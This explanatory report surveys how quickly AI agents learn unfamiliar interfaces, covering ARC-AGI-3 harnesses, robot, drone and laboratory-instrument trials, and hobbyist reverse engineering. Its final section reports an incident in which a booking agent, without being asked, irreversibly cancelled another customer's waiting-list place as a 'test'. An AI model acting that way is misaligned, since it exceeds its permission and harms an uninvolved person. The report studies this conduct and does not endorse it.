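Astra used fewer actions than the human testers but cost more per game. Its highest-scoring run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The comparison of actions also favors Astra in some ways, because it receives the exact color of every cell as text and does not have to finish within a 90-minute session.

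### How two settings tripled a score

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on simple puzzles. The failure was surprising because the model had completed *Pokémon FireRed* and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI found two causes in the official harness.

The first was that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. This is text that a model writes before its reply and users normally do not see. Sol could still read a list of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move.

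The second was that the harness discarded the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit within this limit. Some actions also produce several grids because they start an animation. On a level that takes 50 actions, an agent could lose its first discoveries before it finished.

OpenAI ran the test again with two settings it uses in its own products. One retained the model's reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarized the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI did not publish a separate score for each setting, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

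The new score was not far below the 48 percent that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester. So even before GPT-6 Astra, a commercially available model may have been closer to ordinary human performance than its official score of 7.8 percent suggested. However, the 7.8 percent comes from a different test, which used the harder semi-private games.

The foundation later tested Astra in both harnesses, with several limits on how much the model reasons before it acts.

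| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning usually helped in the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, where even the lowest score was 96.7 percent. The adapter also reduced the cost at every setting. When Astra solved the same game at the same setting in both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter and used 49 percent fewer tokens.

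The first row suggests that preserved reasoning is only part of the explanation. If Astra produced no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to preserve, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points. The most likely cause is that the model could see more of the game's history, so it didn't have to press a button again to find out what it did.

### Existing ability or outside help

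One interpretation is that Astra and Sol could already learn the games, but the standard harness hid this ability. The adapter contains no information about the rules, so everything it preserves comes from the model's own play. It also makes the test more like the one people took, since they could remember their earlier moves.

Chollet accepted part of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings if every customer can use them and the developer did not create them for the benchmark. He rejects harnesses designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

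The other interpretation is that memory is part of the ability to learn, so a harness that manages memory supplies some of what the test measures. TNW notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The foundation also argues that a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. By this standard, Astra's 62.7 percent shows a real weakness, because the standard harness provides all the information needed to solve the games.

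Both interpretations are compatible with the scores. The standard harness measures how well a model learns when it has to choose what to remember, while the adapter measures how well it learns when ordinary software does this for it. The adapter's scores are more relevant to how quickly a commercial agent could learn a new interface, because developers can turn on the same settings.

The adapter's effect also depends on the model. It raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by about 48 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30 and Claude Fable 5.2's by less than 17. Fable seems either to keep more useful notes or to depend less on what they leave out.

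Harnesses designed for the benchmark can supply a method as well as memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It makes the model decide which parts of the grid are objects and write the rules of the game as a program. The model then checks the program against everything that has happened so far, corrects it and uses it to plan.

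On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better with this method than with OpenAI's two settings:

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games |
|---|---:|
| Official | 13.3% |
| With retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

Part of the last increase comes from the way Zeng and colleagues ran the test. If Sol scored below 80 percent on a game, they ran that game again with more reasoning and kept the better result. They also used the public games, which designers can study in advance. The foundation showed how misleading scores on those games can be by publishing a program that learns nothing but scores 100 percent by replaying moves that people had made.

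In April, the foundation concluded that specialized harnesses did not carry over to unfamiliar games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0.0 percent with and without it. The December competition results weaken this conclusion. Tufa Labs and Frieder both scored above 70 percent on games they had not seen, so a harness can contain a method that works for many games of this type. Such a harness may still be of little use outside games on a colored grid.

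Alexis Fox, who worked on the Duke harness, won first place in the competition's paper track with several co-authors. According to Faisal, their approach gives the model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. This general method could also help an agent with a long history of commands on a company server.

### From games to other interfaces

ARC-AGI-3 provides strong evidence that the best agents can learn unfamiliar rules in very few actions. But its games are easier to learn than many real systems. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the rules do not change during play. Nothing happens while the agent is thinking. Some games have an undo command, and the most an agent can lose by making a mistake is some progress. The ARC Prize Foundation cautions that the games have a narrow format and fixed goals, and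 do not reflect the complexity of the real world.

Success in these games also does not guarantee success with simpler rules. GPT-6 Astra almost always failed the earlier drag task with a moving view, possibly because the task looked like ordinary dragging. Almost nothing in ARC-AGI-3 looks familiar, so an agent has less reason to rely on a wrong assumption without testing it.

More complicated rules could also slow agents down. As of July 2026, models had improved little through repeated play of a complex board game on EBR-bench, a test by the research group Epoch AI. That result predates the release of GPT-6 Astra, so it may no longer hold for the strongest agents.

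It is also unclear how much models have practiced on similar games. The foundation believes that models had practiced on puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of static puzzles on colored grids. When it tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the benchmark, but the model used the correct color for each number in its reasoning. This suggests that its training included a lot of material about these puzzles.

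Developers could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them, deliberately or not. Keeping most of ARC-AGI-3's own games private prevents a model from memorizing their solutions, but not from getting used to the format. A model with this practice would learn a new grid game quickly, but might not learn a different kind of interface as quickly.

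## Trials with robots, drones and laboratory instruments

Physical devices are harder to operate than the grid games because a robot can keep moving while the model works out its next command, and a motor that worked yesterday may jam today. Since 2025, researchers have let agents operate a robot dog, a drone, an atomic-scale microscope and ordinary laboratory equipment. Most of these trials are small, and the agent usually had help from documentation, teaching or prior knowledge.

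### A robot dog and eight beginners

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment with a four-legged robot. Eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, had one day to make it fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly assigned four of them to a team that could use Claude. The other four could use only the internet.

The teams began by driving the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to its camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and write a program to steer the robot. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its robot could eventually find the ball, walk up to it and push it around, but not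 bring it back.

Connecting to the robot gave the team without Claude the most trouble. There are several ways to do it, and some of the information online is wrong. The team believed an incorrect claim and ruled out the easiest method. It still hadn't connected by lunch, so the organizers gave it a hint. The team with Claude compared the methods more efficiently and avoided the false claims.

Claude was less useful for some later steps. The team without Claude wrote a steering program faster, although the other team's program was easier to use. The team without Claude also worked out sooner how to track the robot's position. The team with Claude had a tracking solution that was correct except for flipped coordinates, but it switched to a different approach, which failed, before going back to fix the first one.

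### The same robot without a human team

Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, but the model got stuck connecting to the robot. A follow-up also titled *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports three trials in 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the tasks at the highest reasoning setting. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to go on to the next task.

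| | Four tasks that both teams completed | Five tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not completed | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds | 1,045 |

The four shared tasks were connecting to the camera, connecting to the lidar, writing a steering program and tracking the robot's position. A fifth task was recognizing the ball. On each task, Opus 4.7 was at least ten times as fast as the faster team. Its times varied little between trials, except that one attempt at recognizing the ball took much longer, probably because the model chose an outdated algorithm.

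Opus 4.7 moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the starting point, but with too little control to retrieve it. People could retrieve the ball with the hand controller because they saw it drifting off course and adjusted their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task.

The robot is a commercial product with public material online, so these times reflect prior knowledge as well as discovery, and they do not show how fast an agent can learn a device that nobody has described. Opus 4.7 quickly chose the best way to connect, and much of its code worked on the first try, which suggests that it already knew a good deal about this robot or similar ones. After the first phase, Anthropic predicted that AI models would soon be able to use "previously unknown" hardware, but this robot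 was unknown only to the participants. To measure discovery alone, researchers would need a robot with unpublished or altered commands, like the scrambled tools in the software experiments.

The comparison with people also reflects more than learning speed. The teams had to read, discuss and type, and the published results give minutes and lines of code rather than how many things each team tried. The change between the two models is more informative, since the robot and the tasks were the same. In about ten months, Claude went from failing at the first step to completing five tasks in 12 minutes. Ilie and colleagues attribute this to general improvements, because Anthropic had not made a special effort to train the models for robotics. However, the newer model may also have seen more material about this robot.

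### Finding and following a person with a drone

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tests whether models can program a small drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. This ability is useful for search and rescue, but someone could also use it to spy on people. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built the Drone-Bench benchmark and ran the evaluations.

Drone-Bench divides the goal into five sub-tasks: mapping the office from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, recognizing the person, and following them. The models write programs for these sub-tasks, and Andon Labs tests the programs in simulation.

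Staff at Andon Labs, who were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, set a baseline by writing their own programs with the help of coding agents. A model passes a sub-task if its program does at least as well as theirs. This baseline is higher than unaided people would set, but a specialist team with more time could probably beat it.

Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models got further on all five sub-tasks. Fable 5 did best and passed the baseline on every sub-task except mapping, where the best result was about 47 percent of the baseline.

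On a real drone, Fable 5's programs recognized and followed the person better than the baseline programs did. But errors in its map also affected the next two steps, and the drone flew into a wall that the program had misidentified as a doorway. The mission needs all five parts, so one weak part is enough to make it fail. Anthropic and Andon Labs point out that a model whose separate skills improve gradually may therefore suddenly become able to complete the whole mission once it can make a good map.

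Drone-Bench requires less discovery than the experiments with unlabeled tools, because each sub-task specifies what the program receives and what it must produce. The main difficulty is writing a good program. Fable 5 did investigate some things itself. In one run it estimated the tilt of the drone's camera from a video to within four degrees, and in another it built a simplified copy of the test environment. The copy differed from the real environment but helped Fable 5 find bugs before using up a submission.

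All the tests took place indoors in one office layout, with a few people and slow flight. They did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the 47 percent figure for mapping may be out of date.

### Best runs and average runs

Results on Drone-Bench vary from run to run. In ten simulations, the models reached the baseline at least once on four of the five sub-tasks. On average, however, even Fable 5 reached it on only three. Anthropic and Andon Labs found that the average run lags about six months behind the best run. Fable 5's average performance roughly matched the best single runs of models at the beginning of 2026.

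The gap exists because a model needs only one successful run in ten for its best result to reach the baseline. A model with a 20 percent chance of reaching the baseline in each run has an 89 percent chance of reaching it at least once in ten. Its average can still be far below the baseline until its ordinary runs improve. The six months are therefore the time between the first occasional successes and dependable ones.

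This estimate is rough because it comes from five sub-tasks and 15 models. The lag may also differ for other devices. In the second robot dog experiment, for example, Opus 4.7 completed the same five tasks in all three trials.

### Preparing an atomic-scale microscope

A scanning tunneling microscope moves a metal needle just above a surface and measures the tiny electric current between them. It can show individual atoms, but only if the needle's tip is sharp and stable. An expert may spend hours preparing the tip by applying voltage pulses or pressing it lightly into the surface. Either action can sharpen the tip, blunt it or make it pick up loose atoms, and nobody can predict which. The operator can't see the tip's shape and has to infer it from the microscope's images.

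This is harder than learning the hidden dynamics of the screen tasks, because a probe can change what the agent is trying to learn about.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, gave language models this job. The operator defined which settings the agents could read or change, and the harness returned the relevant measurements after each change. A human expert then taught the agents how to prepare a tip and how to tell dirt on the surface from a fault in the tip.

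At first, the agent needed permission for every action. It saved what it learned in written procedures and notes, which totaled 40 entries by the end of the experiments. In its final supervised run, it still needed two messages from the operator. One mistake was changing a setting gradually instead of all at once, which made each press of the tip last far longer than planned.

The agent then worked without human messages. In the first run, GPT-5.6 Sol started with a tip that the researchers had deliberately damaged. It produced a clear image of the atoms after 70.8 minutes, and the researchers' score for how strongly the atoms' regular pattern stood out rose from 20.7 to 295.4. The model used a gentler version of a technique the expert had taught it. It changed its plan twice when an image differed from what it expected. For example, when a bump appeared in the tip's path, it withdrew the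 tip instead of finishing the scan.

In the second run, Claude Opus 5 used a different tip, and the motor that moves the tip across the sample had jammed. The prompt mentioned the jam, and the model succeeded in 116 minutes with a score of 79.5. It applied two identical 5-volt pulses, each lasting a thousandth of a second. The first made the tip worse and the second sharpened it.

An expert confirmed both results, but two successful runs are too few to estimate a success rate. The agent had already been trained, so the times don't measure how long it would need to learn to use the microscope by itself.

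### Faults that the agents could not see

Cheng and colleagues also tested the agents under conditions that their training had not covered.

| Problem | The agent's explanation or response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bent tip, not disclosed | A second point on the tip was interfering | The agent gave up, and a human operator also failed |
| No clean surface within reach | The tip needed replacing or reshaping | Success 29 minutes after a person rotated the sample |
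| Jammed motor, not disclosed | The tip had moved off the sample onto glue | Success after the operator revealed the jam and raised the motor's voltage |
| Jammed motor, disclosed to Claude Opus 5 | Made short moves and checked each one | Success |
| Jammed motor, disclosed to GPT-5.4-mini | Made repeated long moves | Failure |

In the first three cases, the agent noticed that something was wrong but did not find the cause. It tended to choose explanations it had learned from the expert, such as dirt or a double tip. The agents that treated an unfamiliar drag task as ordinary dragging also relied on prior knowledge that did not fit.

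However, more reasoning might not have solved every problem. The operator who took over from the agent knew that the tip was bent and still could not get a fully clear image. Cheng and colleagues say the measurements may not have contained enough information to identify the bend. If two states of a device produce the same readings, a learner can't tell them apart no matter how many times it probes the device.

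The agent also could not carry out some solutions itself. Only a person could rotate the sample, because the microscope has no software control for rotation. The agent could have raised the motor's voltage through software, but the operators had disabled that option for safety.

The last two rows of the table compare models that received the same prompt. Both had information about the fault, but it helped only Opus 5, which adapted by making four moves of 200 to 500 steps. GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model, started with short moves but then repeatedly tried moves of 1,000 to 3,000 steps.

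### Learning from help files and past runs

*LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how fast an agent can start using an unfamiliar instrument. The agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, controlled a robot arm in a chemistry laboratory. The researchers supplied the software that moves the arm but did not modify the other equipment. The agent set a hot plate's temperature by turning the knob with the arm and reading the display through a camera.

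One instrument, a potentiostat, measures how a sample responds to an electrical signal. The agent had no program for it at first, so it read the manufacturer's help files and an example script and wrote its own. It completed its first measurement 14.5 minutes into the run, not counting time spent waiting for the operator. In two later runs, it reused the program and completed its first measurement after 6.4 and 8.0 minutes. Because the agent had documentation, the 14.5 minutes show how fast it could apply instructions to a real instrument.

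The agent saved programs, instructions and measurements for later runs. To find out how much these helped, Xu and colleagues repeated one version of each task without them. The times below, in minutes and seconds, include thinking, programming and robot movement but not fixed waits such as heating.

| Task | First run | Last run with saved materials | Repeat without them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pouring a target weight | 21:22 | 8:40 | 23:12 |
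| Heating a beaker | 25:07 | 19:37 | 25:22 |
| Dividing water between two dishes | 48:23 | 22:17 | 78:46 |
| Calibrating with the potentiostat | 20:14 | 15:27 | Stopped after 34:06 |

The repeats came last but were no faster than the first runs, so the saved materials probably account for most of the improvement. Because the targets and equipment positions changed between runs, the agent could not simply replay its old movements. But Xu and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the difference on a single task could partly be due to chance.

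In the water task, the agent learned by probing how early to stop pouring. It had kept pouring too much because some liquid still arrived after it stopped. In the third run, it measured this extra amount as about 0.8 grams and saved a rule to stop that much earlier. With this rule, it filled both dishes correctly in the next two runs, using a single pour per dish.

The agent later combined 13 of its 14 saved programs to make two electrically conductive gels, which had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per meter. A gel that the researchers made by hand measured 0.71.

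Other robot studies found large gains from experience. Xu and colleagues report in *WetRobo* (2026) that an agent took 2 hours and 40 minutes to open an incubator door the first time and 3.5 minutes to open it again. They also compared a coding agent with a neural network trained on demonstrations from one laboratory. Both could remove a bottle cap in that laboratory, but only the coding agent could do it in a second one. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), notes from one model helped a weaker model succeed more often and faster. One agent can therefore save another some of the exploration, as in the experiments with scientific software.

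### Dependence on documentation and adapters

Most agents that operate laboratory instruments rely on information or software that people prepared for them. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez (2025) used ChatGPT to write control programs for an electrical meter and a motorized platform. The meter uses a common standard that many software libraries support. For the platform, which has a more specialized protocol, the researchers added information from the manufacturer's documentation to the prompts.

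A common alternative is an adapter, a program that translates an instrument's own commands into a form that other software can use. In *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026), the agent's developers built a Python interface that connects it to a machine for depositing thin films. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes a similar adapter for microscopes. It runs entirely on the computer attached to the instrument, partly because many facilities do not let such computers connect to outside networks.

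Adapters take a lot of work. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in California where programmers had to write adapters by hand for 28 devices of 16 types. It also mentions Coscientist, an early chemistry agent that had to read the manufacturer's documentation for each new instrument.

Some instruments have a graphical program but no public API. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Owl·AuraID 1.0* that important steps in using such programs are often undocumented and known only to experienced operators. Their agent uses the same screens as a person, but experts first demonstrate the procedures, which the system stores as reusable skills.

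In August 2026, Anthropic introduced the Model Hardware Standard, a common format for device adapters that also describes each device. Users can add facts that an agent could not find in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. Anthropic reports that the standard cuts the time needed to connect laboratory equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. It works only with devices that have a programmable interface.

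None of these studies withheld the documentation to see how the agent would manage, so they do not show that agents need it. Researchers who want a working laboratory have good reason to give an agent all the help they can. Agents also continue to explore when they have an adapter. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and watched through a camera how the beam moved, until it could write a program that aligned the laser automatically.

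### Delay, noise, wear and irreversible errors

Even a small number of probes can take a long time if each one involves a delay. A computer can complete in minutes the 47 calls that reveal what all the scrambled tools do. If each call instead required a hot plate to settle for ten minutes, they would take almost eight hours. In the gel experiment by Xu and colleagues, fixed waits took up about two hours of a 3-hour, 39-minute run, and a faster model could not have shortened them.

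Slow thinking causes a different problem when the device keeps moving. Xie and colleagues warned that language models were unsuitable for experiments that require decisions in less than a second. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tested nine agents on simulated robot tasks, found that repeated calls to a model delay actions too much for some tasks. One solution is to let the agent learn slowly and save the result as a fast program. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), agents develop such programs on a real robot, and the finished programs run without the language model.

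A single noisy result can mislead the agent. Repeating a probe helps only if the agent can return the device to the same starting state. The microscope agent couldn't do this because every pulse could reshape the tip. The water-pouring agent had to correct its rule again in the fifth run, increasing the margin from 0.8 to 1.2 grams.

Wear can make an agent's knowledge of a tool out of date. While the microscope's motor was jammed, three commands totaling 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometers, so the agent could no longer tell where the tip was from its record of commands. This form of drift happened without any change to the software, and the commands still appeared to work.

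Some errors permanently damage equipment or use up materials. One of the agents that worked without saved materials cracked a dish before it measured anything, and the operator ended the run. In the first robot dog experiment, the team with Claude told its robot to walk at one meter per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five meters away. An organizer caught the robot in time. Even small error rates add up in a long procedure. If each step has a 99 percent chance of success, a 20-step procedure succeeds about 82 percent of the time.

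Learning is easier when the agent can safely start again. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents repeatedly reset the scene, run a program on a real robot, check the result and improve the program. They succeeded 99 percent of the time on tasks such as placing pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. The agents had many attempts, so this result does not show how quickly they would learn with only a few.

An agent may also misunderstand what it sees. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Claude that foam in protein samples was a physical problem, not a software bug. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when they read a description of the situation, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated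 robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use.

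## Reports from everyday use and from incidents

Many manufacturers do not publish the protocols their devices use, so owners can control them only through the official app. Some owners now ask coding agents, which write and run programs, to work out the protocol. Their reports give times and costs from real projects, but these projects were not controlled experiments.

### Studio lights and an old telephone

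The web developer Wes Bos wanted to control his Amaran studio lights without the manufacturer's app, so he gave the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Bos reports in *Reverse Engineering the Amaran Bluetooth Mesh Protocol with Claude Code /goal* that the agent worked for 3.5 hours, cost $91.34, and produced a program that controls the lights directly over Bluetooth. His post is one short paragraph, and he does not mention whether he had to help.

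*Reverse engineering a Viking VoIP phone protocol with Claude Code* (Starkov, 2026) describes a similar project in more detail. Boris Starkov, who works on voice agents at ElevenLabs, wanted to put a red telephone in a conference booth so that visitors could pick it up and talk to an AI agent. The phone has no screen or buttons, and its settings can only be changed with old Windows software, but everyone at the company used a Mac. Starkov could not find a public description of the phone's protocol.

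Starkov estimates that the work took a couple of days and between $10 and $100 of model use. Claude Code chose the experiments and wrote the programs. Starkov operated the manufacturer's software, restarted the phone when necessary and reported what he heard. Claude once asked him to pick up the handset and count the beeps. He answered three, Claude replied that it expected two or four, and he corrected his answer to two.

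Starkov had no background in security and says he could not have solved the protocol problems himself. The phone worked in the booth. He also published Claude's findings as instructions, so another agent can set up the same model of phone without rediscovering them. He wrote on one slide that AI made the work ten times faster, but he did not measure this. In the talk, he says AI made the project possible for him.

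Both agents used the manufacturer's software as well as trial and error. Bos's agent studied the manufacturer's apps. Starkov's agent spent hours on an approach that failed because the phone accepted new settings but lost them when it restarted, and it found the solution only with the help of the manufacturer's software. The software gave both agents a working example of correct use, like the demonstrations in the experiments by Patel and colleagues. An agent would probably take longer to learn a device that has no existing software.

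Starkov also says the work would have been much harder if the phone had used stronger protection. This fits the theory, in which a secret takes far longer to find than an undescribed control.

### How lower costs change what people try

In July 2026, Simon Willison wrote in *11 posts tagged “reverse-engineering”* that he kept hearing of people who had used coding agents to automate devices in their homes. Experienced programmers could do this before, but it was rarely worth the effort. An undocumented interface can also change at any time, so anything built on it might need repeated repairs. Willison argues that agents have reduced the effort lost when an attempt fails and the effort needed to repair a program or start again.

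Suppose a working automation is worth $300 to someone. If building it would take them 20 hours and their time is worth $30 an hour, the project costs $600 and isn't worth doing even if success is certain. An agent that costs $90 per attempt and succeeds half the time makes the project worth trying, because the expected benefit is $150. If an update to the device later breaks the program, a new attempt costs another $90.

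In this example, the agent is less reliable than the programmer, but more people have a reason to try. The number of success stories can therefore grow quickly even if agents get no better at learning interfaces.

### Rebuilding closed video games

A larger group of projects involves commercial video games. Programmers write a game as source code, which software translates into the machine code that a computer runs. Publishers usually sell only the machine code. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of such games, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (October 2026). This work used to take teams of volunteers years. On October 15, decomp.dev, a site for hobbyists who rebuild games, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. Mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft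 Office products also appeared, though their legal status is unclear.

TechSpot explains in *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) that rebuilding games suits agents because software can check the result against the original. An agent can write a piece of source code, translate it into machine code and compare that machine code with the same piece of the game. The piece is correct if the two match, and otherwise the agent can see where they differ and try again.

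The comparison serves the same purpose as the teacher in Angluin's algorithm, which confirms a proposed model or gives a counterexample. Most devices offer no such check. An agent's program may turn a lamp on and dim it correctly even if the agent has misunderstood the lamp's other commands.

The agent can also inspect the whole game, and a failed comparison does no damage. Fast progress on games is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an agent could learn to operate a remote system whose code it cannot see.

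### A controlled test with message formats

Success stories don't show how reliably a model can work out a protocol. In *SEMPRE*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this job, recovering the format of the messages. A message is a row of bytes, the basic units of computer data, divided into fields. For example, a message to a lamp might have one byte for the kind of command, two for the lamp's number and one for the brightness. The analyst has to find where each field begins and ends, its type (such as a number or text) and its role (such as giving the length of the message).

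SEMPRE combines a language model, OpenAI's o3, with software that runs a program on a message and records how the program handles each byte. The model uses this record to divide the message into fields and label them. It keeps the labels it is most confident about, uses them to correct the rest, and repeats this until the result stops improving.

The researchers compared SEMPRE with six earlier tools on 360 messages from eight well-known protocols. They also had o3 do the same task without SEMPRE's structure. They added 26 messages from three obscure protocols whose formats o3 was unlikely to have memorized.

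The scores combine two measures: the share of a system's answers that are correct and the share of the real fields that it finds. Suppose a message has ten fields, and a system marks eight, of which six are right. It is correct 75 percent of the time and finds 60 percent of the fields. The combined score, called F1, is

2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

A perfect score is 1. The table includes BinPRE, the best of the earlier tools.

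| Test | SEMPRE | o3 alone | BinPRE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Eight well-known protocols** | | | |
| Boundaries | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Types | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Roles | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| **Three obscure protocols** | | | |
| Boundaries | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Types | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Roles | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.11 |

On its own, o3 was unreliable. Its boundary scores ranged from 0.27 on one industrial protocol to 1.00 on a simple protocol for transferring files. Its scores also varied between tests of the same protocol. On DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, it scored below 0.50 in a pilot study and 0.70 in the main comparison.

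On the well-known protocols, SEMPRE's largest lead over BinPRE was on field types, where it scored 0.72 to BinPRE's 0.14. Part of this gap comes from strict scoring, because the researchers counted BinPRE's answer as wrong whenever it gave several possible types for a field, even if one of them was right. o3 alone also did far better than BinPRE on types, so the model contributed a lot even without the added structure.

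The structure still made a clear difference. In a smaller test with ten messages per protocol, Xu, Huang and colleagues removed the repeated corrections and the search for messages nested inside other messages. The boundary score fell from 0.76 to 0.58, and the role score from 0.74 to 0.51.

SEMPRE scored much lower on types for the obscure protocols but about the same as before on boundaries and roles, so prior knowledge seems to help most with types. But 26 messages are a small sample, and the code for all three protocols is public, so o3 may have seen some of it in training.

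SEMPRE's score for boundaries on the well-known protocols also depended on the model, falling to 0.58 when DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus replaced o3. Both models are from 2025, and a current model would probably do better, with or without the added structure. On one protocol, less than a tenth of the recorded data fit within o3's input limit.

These results are compatible with the hobbyists' reports, because the models in the study could not send a message to a live device and see what happened, while Starkov's agent could test its ideas on the phone. Testing matters because small errors add up. SEMPRE found 75 percent of the fields in the well-known protocols. If each field had an independent 75 percent chance of being right, a message with eight fields would be completely right only 10 percent of the time. An agent with a live device may notice such an error when the device fails to respond as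 expected.

A hobbyist also needs only part of the protocol. Bos could use his lights once the program handled the functions he wanted, but the study counted every field.

An agent can need very little data if it has the program that reads the messages. SEMPRE analyzes each message separately. In a test on ten messages from Mirai, malicious software that infects internet-connected devices, SEMPRE found all the field boundaries in nine messages, and BinPRE did so in two. Defenders can use such results to recognize malicious traffic.

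### Selection bias in success stories

People are more likely to write about a project that worked than about one that failed. Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent to work out how to operate a device, and 10 percent succeed. If half of those who succeed write about it but only 2 percent of the others do, there will be 50 reports of success and 18 of failure, so 74 percent of the reports will describe a success. For a second agent that succeeded 50 percent of the time, the figure would be 96 percent. The two agents would look similar in published reports even though the second is five times as likely to succeed.

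A year before Starkov's project, for example, three senior engineers at ElevenLabs tried to set up the same phone with ChatGPT's help and failed. The phone then lay unused, and the failure became public only because Starkov later succeeded. A better model may explain his success, but he also had a different tool and may have kept trying for longer.

The bias also affects reported times. Suppose half of all devices take an agent 4 hours to learn and the other half take 40, but everyone gives up after 10. Every reported success will have taken 4 hours, although the true average is 22.

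People also choose which devices to try. A lamp that turns on or a phone that rings gives immediate feedback, and both have existing software that an agent can study. Devices without these advantages may be less common in the published stories because fewer people try them or because more attempts fail.

A planned trial can avoid much of this bias by choosing the tasks in advance and reporting the failures, as Anthropic did in Project Fetch. The hobbyist cases do not show how long a typical device would take, but they do show what is possible. At least one agent produced a working program for a device with no public protocol in only 3.5 hours and for less than $100.

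### A gym booking in Australia

The hobbyists gave their agents permission to experiment on devices they owned. In 2026, agents doing routine tasks also tried out interfaces without permission. These incidents show that agents can do this without being told to look for undocumented functions. But they cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents had similar tasks and stayed within the intended limits.

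In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked an agent to get him into a popular gym class. The agent booked classes months beyond the normal limit and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo, according to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026). There is little doubt that this agent was responsible, because Andrew was using it himself and the report quotes its messages.

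The agent used Anthropic's Claude and ran on OpenClaw, a platform that connects a model to tools such as a browser and email. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products and had been testing the platform. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the case the next day, but it based the notice on the ABC report, so the notice is not independent confirmation.

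Andrew had partly prompted the agent's behavior. He was fourth on the waiting list and had asked whether the agent could move him to the top, but he had not asked it to remove anyone. The agent told him that it had canceled the first person's place as a test and that he was now third. The test also advanced the task, and it had a lasting effect on someone else.

In the experiments with scrambled tools, a wrong guess wasted one action. In this incident, the agent tried a command on a real person's booking and learned that it worked. Even an agent that learns quickly can cause harm this way, because a single probe may be irreversible.

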